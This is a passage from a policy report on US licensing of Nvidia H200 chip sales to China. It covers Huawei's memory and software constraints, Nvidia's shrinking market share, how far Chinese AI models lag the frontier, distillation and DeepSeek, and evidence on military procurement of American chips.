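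Memory limits only part of Huawei's production, however. Epoch AI expects half of the company's 2026 output to be the 950PR, which uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. H200s have three times the bandwidth and could in principle take customers from that chip. But Chinese chipmakers show no sign of accumulating unsold stock. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026. The article attributes the increases to the cost of scarce HBM, but buyers with a good alternative could have refused to pay.

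This suggests that sales would hold down Huawei's prices before reducing its output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000. If that price included a 20% increase, and Huawei sold all 1.5 million chips it may make in 2026 at that price, the increase would bring in $5 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the 950PR should be cheaper. Competition from H200s might have prevented the increase.

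### Software is different

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, improves when demanding customers use it. When a developer training a large model runs into slow or faulty parts of the software, Huawei's engineers fix them and may change the design of the next chip. Nvidia has benefited from this kind of feedback for years. Huawei is far behind, and DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

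Chip sales affect Huawei's software more directly than they affect its other limits, because each large developer that moves back to Nvidia stops sending Huawei bug reports. Epoch AI is otherwise skeptical that Huawei can catch up, but it thinks the controls could start a cycle in which scarce compute pushes Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips and their work makes the chips more attractive. Chinese developers may also be more willing than Western ones to show a chipmaker how their models work, since many already publish them.

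So far, the cycle is weak. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which suggests that licensed sales would slow the progress of Huawei's CANN software. Better software would make Huawei's chips more useful and easier to sell, but it wouldn't relieve the memory shortage, so it would matter most once Huawei can make as many chips as it wants.

### Nvidia's share of the market

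Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China has fallen sharply, though estimates differ on how far.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the US controls | 95% | IDC |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% or 40% | IDC; Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | 8% | Bernstein |

The figures from IDC, a market research company, come from Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай* and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Those from the investment bank Bernstein come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). IDC and Bernstein may count different products, so the table is more reliable for the direction of change than for its rate.

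Nvidia lost much of its share of the Chinese market while it could still legally sell the A800, the H800 and then the H20. Buyers may have turned to Huawei because Nvidia's permitted chips were worse, or because Huawei's had improved. The license requirement of April 2025 is a better test of whether sales slow China's chip industry, because it stopped sales of the H20 when Chinese companies were buying it in large numbers.

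IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips to China in the first half of 2025 and all other companies about 700,000. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 and the others 1.33 million. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's rivals therefore gained slightly more units than Nvidia lost, as Huang would predict.

But much of Huawei's growth was already under way in April 2025. By then it had stockpiled nearly three million TSMC-made dies, and the foreign HBM was already in China. Huawei collected these parts while Nvidia was still selling the H20, so it must have planned to expand despite the competition. Without such a stockpile, Cambricon reached only a fifth of its reported 2026 target in the first half of the year, despite very little legal competition from Nvidia. Its 5% share of the market in that period comes to about 100,000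 chips.

IDC's 2026 figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips is also puzzling, because almost no licensed H200s had reached China by mid-July, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips there in the first half of the year. The figure may include older stock, weaker chips that need no license and smuggled chips, but IDC did not say which models it counted. In May, Huang said Nvidia's market share was zero. He and IDC could both be right if he meant only Nvidia's own sales of its leading chips.

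### Studies of Chinese companies

Economists have mostly studied earlier controls, by comparing affected Chinese companies with similar unaffected ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on products with military uses. BIS had proposed to control 77 product categories but dropped 18, so the study could compare companies that had imported controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. After the rule, the affected companies spent 49% more on research and development (R&D) and filed 41% more patent applications, relative to the comparison group.

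The most relevant result is that patent applications by their Chinese suppliers in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled. These suppliers made local versions of the controlled products, so they were in roughly the position Huawei is in today. This is the best statistical evidence that shutting out an American seller encourages its Chinese rivals to innovate. But a company can apply for patents without being able to make a working memory stack, and the suppliers of 2007 did not face today's controls on chipmaking equipment.

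Studies of the Entity List give that view less support. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 companies on the list with similar companies not on it and found that those on the list later filed fewer and less-cited patents. The decline occurred only among companies that had worked with American inventors. Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones filed slightly more patents, which is consistent with the 2007 study, though the effect was much smaller.

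Other researchers disagree about whether Chinese companies invest more in R&D after being added to the US Entity List. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found an increase, using data from 2017 to 2022 on companies traded on China's stock exchanges. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in company data from 2015 to 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that R&D intensity rose by about 17% in the year after companies were added to the list, partly because of government subsidies.

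R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise because revenue falls. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cuts a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, without making it more likely to fail. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 million yuan spends 10 million on research. If its revenue falls by 58%, to 42 million, and its research budget falls to 6 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10% to 14% even though it spends 40% less on research.

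Patent counts have a similar problem, because companies file patents where they expect to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applicants filed 9% to 40% fewer patents in the United States after US restrictions, relative to a comparison group. The paper suggests that the shrinking American market gave them less reason to file. Their US filings could therefore have fallen even if they invented as much as before.

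A bigger problem is that most of these studies measure what happens to companies that lose American products or partners. Licensing H200s would leave Huawei on the Entity List and SMIC without the best chipmaking machines. It would change only whether Huawei has an American competitor in China. Only the findings on suppliers come close to addressing that question.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for ITIF, which wants fewer controls, models a complete break between the US and China in semiconductors. It predicts that American companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, while companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain far more. But the model covers all kinds of chips. Chinese chipmakers would probably take a larger share of Nvidia's lost sales, because companies from other countries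 have little to offer in place of an H200.

### What Beijing planned before 2022

China's push for its own chips began before the October 2022 controls. Its 2014 plan to lead the chip supply chain relied on government money and technology from foreign partners. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* counts the $47.5 billion fund of May 2024 as the third round of state investment in a decade. Huawei released CANN in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List.

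Open trade did not weaken China's policy of building its own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2018, American companies could sell a range of products and services throughout China's chip industry, and that this helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Chinese companies could learn from the American products they bought.

But the plans alone did little to move buyers of AI chips away from Nvidia, which still had about 95% of the market before the controls, years after Beijing adopted its policy. Chinese technology companies wanted the best chips, and officials had either not tried to stop them or not succeeded. The market was young, though, and Huawei had only recently entered it, so it is hard to know how long Nvidia's dominance would have lasted. This history supports the view that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance without the controls,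 but not the stronger claim that China's chipmakers would have found customers just as quickly.

Beijing is also willing to replace revenue that Huawei loses to H200 sales, which makes it harder to weaken the company by taking its revenue. If competition from H200s cost Huawei as much as $5 billion a year, the 2024 fund alone could cover the loss for more than nine years. Beijing would have to take that money from other projects, however, and a subsidy can't replace the experience of serving demanding customers.

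### Beijing's restraint on H200 purchases

The licensing policy of January 2026 allowed Chinese companies to buy American chips as fast at arithmetic as the H100 for the first time since 2023, but Chinese officials blocked most of these purchases. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in the first half of the year. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese designs to make up about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. It later raised its forecast to nearly 90%, citing the government's encouragement of domestic chips.

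This is strong evidence that Washington can't create dependence by itself. If Beijing doesn't let ByteDance install H200s, ByteDance can't come to depend on them, and Huawei doesn't lose it as a customer. But Huang's claim remains largely untested, because Beijing has refused most of the chips Washington has offered. The record doesn't show what would happen to Huawei if Chinese companies could buy as many as they wanted.

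China's restraint may also be a bargaining move. After Washington approved H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. According to the Congressional Research Service, they reportedly also pressed Washington to relax its controls on HBM, and may have been seeking better chips than the H20. Four months after the H20 licenses, Trump offered the H200, a more powerful chip, though this doesn't show that China had planned for that result.

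If Beijing had simply been bargaining for better chips, it should have bought large numbers of H200s once Washington offered them. Instead, it admitted the chips slowly and kept many of them out of the mainland, though it could still have been waiting for Blackwell chips. Its interest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is better evidence of its aims, because Chinese chipmakers need separate memory for their own products, while a country that mainly wanted to run Nvidia's chips would have little use for it. If Beijing was bargaining over HBM, it was using its power to refuse American chips as a way to build up Huawei.

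In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) cites industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Beijing's actions in 2026 fit that view, but state media have a reason to persuade Americans that the controls are pointless.

### The China that faced no controls

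No one can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without controls, and the effects of the actual controls are hard to separate because the October 2022 rule restricted finished AI chips and chipmaking equipment at the same time. The chip restrictions protected Huawei from competition with Nvidia, but the equipment restrictions made Huawei's own chips harder to produce. Caixin's *Chinese Semiconductor Stocks Nosedive as U.S. Tightens Chip Export Controls* (2022) reported that shares in Chinese chip companies fell sharply in the week after BIS issued the rule. Investors evidently expected the harm to outweigh the protection, but their reaction doesn't show how large either effect was.

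The effect of sales on China's chip industry may be clearer once memory is less scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Chinese memory makers supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei might then be able to make more chips than it can easily sell in competition with an American company. Until then, licensed sales can reduce Huawei's prices and slow its software development, but they probably have little effect on how many chips it makes.

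## Whether more chips would close the gap in frontier AI

Chinese companies have released strong AI models throughout the chip controls. Jensen Huang takes this as a sign that they already have enough compute, while Chris McGuire expects the shortage to hurt them more as frontier models grow. How much licensed H200s would help depends on which part of their work the developers lack chips for and how much they can achieve by other means.

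### From chips to a finished model

Before training a large model, developers try out ideas on smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for such experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers with little compute, use much more for experiments than for final training runs. A compute shortage at this step is hard for outsiders to see, because researchers test fewer ideas, or test them only on small models, and the next model is somewhat worse than it could have been.

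BIS let Nvidia sell 75,000 H200s to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which is enough for each company to do the final training run of one large model at a time. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. At a third of their rated speed, 75,000 H200s could train Kimi K2.5 in under three days and GPT-5 in about a month. During that month, the company couldn't use those chips to run experiments or serve customers. A developer short of chips will probably train smaller models or release them less often.

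After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts at problems. This partly resembles running a model, so even an H20 is useful for it. A single attempt at a long task, such as breaking into a company's network, can take millions of tokens, so a chip shortage at this step would probably hurt performance on long tasks first.

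Finally, the company has to run the model for its customers. If chips run short, users notice within hours because answers slow down and connections drop. Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*.

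### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap by how long ago the leading model scored as well as the follower does now. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adds private tests that developers can't prepare for. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking skills. Several of the comparisons are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones.

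| Source and date | Comparison | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open and best closed models | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 |

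Epoch AI's four-month figure covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The rule is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled scores. If it had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

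The four-month gap is between open and closed models, which don't correspond exactly to Chinese and American ones. Google and OpenAI publish some open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. Including closed Chinese models may have made little difference that spring, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-closed gap would widen even if China's capabilities stayed the same.

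CAISI estimates a longer lag because it used harder tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. Epoch AI's figure probably understates the gap because, as Epoch acknowledges, open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

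Both models AISI tested are Chinese. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The larger lag on the longer task would be expected if Chinese developers were short of compute for reinforcement learning, but AISI cautions that it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long task.

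AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. Its GLM-5.2 result gives little support for one technology executive's forecast, in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that "soon there won't be a gap at all". The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier, before two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, but the AISI and Epoch tests differ too much to show a trend.

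The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard based on users' preferences within hours of its launch in July 2026, but it trailed the best American models by a wide margin on hacking in a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, according to The Decoder. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March. That figure is a 39-point difference divided by a rating of about 1,464, and the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. On the usual rating scale, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

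By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that tighter controls might lead to a gap of up to nine months.

### Why a gap in months is not a gap in chips

How many months a developer lags depends on how quickly the frontier advances and what it can learn from the leader, as well as on its compute, so the lag is not proportional to the compute gap. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself put China about 13 months behind. Chinese developers recover about half of that by learning from the outputs of American models, which leaves 6.5 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling adds a little over three months to the lag before that recovery.

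Individual models can differ widely from any such rule. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored only one point lower, with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Chinese companies also train models on chips they rent abroad, so a good Chinese model may be weak evidence about the chips inside China.

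### Signs of a shortage

Chinese executives complained publicly about compute in January 2026. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at a Beijing conference that the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could catch up in three to five years but called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Such remarks help companies that want American chips, but Z.ai had just raised money by listing in Hong Kong and had little to gain from telling investors that it was falling behind. By June, Tang sounded more optimistic. When Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

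Chinese executives gave more specific warnings after the November controls on foreign data centers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's compute deficit could get worse over the next two years. Lau's statement deserves more weight than most because he was giving investors bad news about a particular product.

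Release schedules support the same conclusion, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new controls could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because China doesn't have enough spare capacity to replace it. The sources attribute both companies' delays partly to American measures against copying, so limited access to chips isn't the only cause.

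In 2025, the chip shortage was most obvious to users. A few days after launching Kimi K2 that July, Moonshot admitted that the model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Mint sees the shortage as one reason Chinese companies publish their models, since others with chips can then serve the customers they can't.

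The developers' hardware choices are perhaps better evidence than their statements. Moonshot prefers to rent American chips overseas, despite the legal and practical difficulties, and only planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training after Washington tightened the rules. Because of the same rules, Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on its own subsidiary's chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

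Money could be the tighter limit for some of them. UBS estimated that China's big internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. They might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. But at $27,000 each, the 3.44 million chips in the license applications would cost about $93 billion. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected the four largest Chinese companies to invest $102 billion in total in 2026. Even if both governments had agreed to the sales, buyers probably could not have paid for all those chips within one year.

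### Doing without the chips

Greater efficiency helps Chinese developers catch up only if they gain more from it than American developers do. If both sides adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI uses this test to judge three ways of competing with less compute.

DeepSeek is good at inventing better methods, and a shortage of chips gives it a reason to take risks on ideas that save compute. But testing new methods also takes compute, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Developers with more chips can also afford to hire more of the best researchers. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American companies can use it too.

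**Reproducing other companies' methods.** After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several competitors had their own within months. A follower can skip some of the leader's failed experiments, but it still has to work out the details and then train a model for perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

**Distillation** means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI finds the evidence for it the most convincing, and guesses that it cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to teach smaller Qwen models much of its reasoning, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

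Distillation has limits. R1 solved 71.5% of the questions on a graduate-level science test. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1% after training on R1's answers, and one with 1.5 billion got only 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. They still need their own reinforcement learning, which takes chips, to learn long tasks.

It is disputed how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. But one of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because collecting answers from Anthropic and OpenAI had become so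 difficult, The Business Times reports. If distillation does close half the gap, blocking it could set Chinese developers back more than refusing them H200s would.

### DeepSeek

Both sides of the export debate cite DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, the company said that training the model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The following month it released R1, a version of V3 with additional training for reasoning. DeepSeek later said this additional training cost about $294,000.

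The claim about V3 is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, that averages about 330 trillion operations a second per chip. This is a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, which a good team can achieve. But the $5.6 million covers only the one successful run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a company must spend to be able to train such a model.

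Critics of the controls concluded that China could build competitive models with a fraction of America's compute. Epoch AI partly agrees, since it estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Amodei concluded instead that the controls mattered more now that China had such capable developers.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023, so the model is a weak test of whether denying China advanced chips works. V3 shows that a skilled team could do well with a few thousand fast American chips, but not what the team could have done without them. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips and failed.

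R1's success was also more limited than the excitement about it suggested. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 came out four months after a preview of o1 and did not fully catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models of mid-2026.

DeepSeek's progress over the next year is better evidence for efficiency. From V3 to V3.2, released in December 2025, its models' score on Epoch AI's index rose from 133 to 146, while their estimated training compute grew by only about a quarter. Much of the gain probably came from reasoning, an approach OpenAI had introduced. The estimates may also leave out some of the compute used for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledged in its V3.2 paper that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed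 models because it was trained with less compute.

V4 Pro, from April 2026, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. AISI calculated that one long hacking test would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. However, V4 Pro did worse on that test than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was cheaper than Opus 4.5 and already seven months old. Efficiency has let DeepSeek charge very low prices and stay within a year of the frontier, but nothing in V4 Pro's results suggests that the company is about to overtake the leaders.

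### What licensed chips could add

The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough estimate of what H200 sales would do. Full use of the approvals would raise Chinese companies' compute by 35%, counting the chips they rent abroad, or by 55%, counting only chips inside China. If doubling compute shortens China's lag by a little over three months, the approved chips would shorten it by about one and a half to two months. Nvidia's estimated sales through October would shorten it by four to ten days. Distillation might halve both effects.

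These estimates assume that developers would divide the new chips among research, training and customers as they do now, and that American compute would stay the same. If Chinese companies used most of the H200s to serve customers, their next models would improve less. If one company put 75,000 of them into research, it could gain more than the national average. Chips may also become more valuable for research. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, the companies with the most compute will be able to speed up their research considerably by running many copies of their best models. Extra chips would then help Chinese developers more than past experience suggests, but American companies, which have far more chips, would benefit too.

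It also matters who gets the chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can fund AI research from their other businesses and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times considers smaller developers like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai much more exposed, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. None of these three is among the H200 buyers for which the press has reported quantities. Unless they are among the unnamed buyers, they would have to rent licensed chips from competitors such as Alibaba and Tencent.

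## Whether licensed chips would serve China's military

Chips licensed to a commercial buyer could help China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in three ways. A military unit could obtain the chips. A weapons supplier or a laboratory that works for the PLA could rent time on them. Or a civilian company could use them to train a better model, which the PLA could then adopt without anyone breaking a promise.

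The January 2026 certifications deal mainly with the first two.

| Route to military benefit | What the certifications require | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct use | The chips are not for military users or purposes | Resale or theft after delivery |
| Renting by suppliers and laboratories | Cloud providers screen their customers and keep out military users and Entity List companies | Suppliers that are on no list and hide their military work |
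| Adoption of civilian AI | Cloud providers give the military no remote access to algorithms trained on the chips | Models from companies that rent out nothing, and perhaps any model published for download |

### What the PLA asks for

Most of the public evidence on direct military use comes from procurement notices, in which military units and institutes invite bids or announce winners. An invitation shows that a unit wanted a product and thought someone could supply it, and an award shows that a supplier promised to deliver it. Neither proves that the chips arrived, and the PLA presumably doesn't advertise its most sensitive purchases.

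The largest collection comes from WireScreen, a business-intelligence company. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, nearly half the time Nvidia's A100 or A800, according to The Wire China. This figure counts requests rather than chips, and some of the requests may predate the October 2022 controls.

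Tom's Hardware reports that some notices named the chips and others only listed specifications that fit them, so the analysts had to interpret some of the notices. They may also have missed purchases, since sellers often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers, according to Costello. He concludes that the controls caused shortages for military buyers but did not stop their purchases.

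Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has read thousands of the PLA's AI-related notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA sought advanced American-designed AI hardware in hundreds of notices from 2023 to 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s for research on modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Another notice, two months later, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell from such notices how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many notices require Chinese technology.

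*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the nonprofit research group C4ADS, looks instead at universities and research institutes. It counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, that these institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It describes four cases, three of them awarded contracts and one a tender that had no winner yet. The stated purposes were medical AI, a communications platform, remote control of a container terminal and a smart classroom. C4ADS sees a military risk because of who the buyers are, but some of their defense ties are loose. Peking University, for instance, has "indirect ties" to the defense industry. The report is good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but weak evidence that the PLA used them.

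Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Chinese buyers, some of them military organizations doing AI research, have obtained advanced Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. NPR doesn't report how many of those chips went to the military.

The dated notices show that parts of the PLA want American chips and look for them without a license. That is a reason to distrust a buyer's promises, but it also means that refusing licenses would not stop unlicensed purchases. These notices all came before the first deliveries of licensed H200s, so they are not evidence of what happens to those chips.

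### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang said in July 2025 that China's military would avoid US AI technology. He argued that the PLA "simply can't rely on it", since Washington could limit it at any time, and that China already has plenty of supercomputers (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*).

The procurement notices contradict the first claim, at least as a general rule. Huang's reasoning applies best to equipment that the PLA must maintain and replace for decades, such as the processors in a missile. A laboratory that wants to run simulations this year has less reason to fear a cutoff, because the chips it already owns would keep working. The notices that require Chinese technology suggest that PLA buyers worry about depending on foreign suppliers, but not enough to stop all of them from seeking US chips.

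His second reason is more plausible, especially for weapons simulation. When BIS imposed the 2022 controls, it believed China was already using supercomputers for nuclear explosive work. But if the PLA has all the computing power it needs, selling H200s or refusing to sell them makes little direct difference.

By December 2026, Huang was less dismissive. He told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He added that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated AI chips.

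### Suppliers and rented chips

A military supplier can use an H200 without owning one. Costello found that military buyers increasingly turned to intermediaries, shell companies and firms that sell computing time. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 notice in which a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s.

The January rule forbids such rentals on licensed chips, but the cloud provider has to recognize the customer. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* suggests how hard that could be. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, which are better evidence of actual business than requests. Traditional defense companies led, but "nontraditional vendors", as the study calls them, won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition. Of the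 1,560 winning organizations CSET identified, 1,222 (78%) appear only once. A cloud provider that checked customers against a list of established defense contractors could still miss most of these organizations.

Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, Shepardson and Freifeld report.

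At least one approved buyer has reported ties to Range Intelligent Computing, a data center operator that has sold computing capacity to Chinese military contractors. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation of November 2026, reports that Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology got a license to buy H200s. Yindun's executives reportedly have ties to Range's founder, and the company reportedly works partly out of a Range data center. These ties don't establish that Yindun would rent H200s to those contractors, but a review of customer-screening procedures ought to examine them.

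Li Bin, who chairs the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, also founded New Matrix, one of the installers whose offices reporters found empty. In one of the C4ADS cases, a Unigroup subsidiary that wasn't an authorized Nvidia distributor supplied four restricted A100s to a state research institute. It isn't known whether Li was involved in that sale.

### The Chinese Military Companies list

Much of the criticism of the licenses relies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese Military Companies, also called the 1260H list after the section of law that created it. The Pentagon must update it every year through 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) reports that the June 2026 edition has 188 companies. They include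 Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the robot maker Unitree.

The legal definition is broad enough to include companies that don't sell weapons. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a company qualifies if it is owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, Chinese military or security bodies, or if it contributes to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion. It must also operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon removed ten companies in June because it found that they did not, which doesn't mean they had stopped working with the PLA.

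Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't prohibit exports to a company. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies or firms they control, and a year later it must also stop buying most of their products through others. The January certifications refer to BIS's Entity List and the EAR's definition of a military end user, not to the Pentagon's list. A law requiring the Commerce Department to report to Congress on certain licenses likewise covers companies on the Entity List and BIS's Military End-User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Being on the Pentagon's list would not by itself require a license for exports to Tencent to be included in that report.

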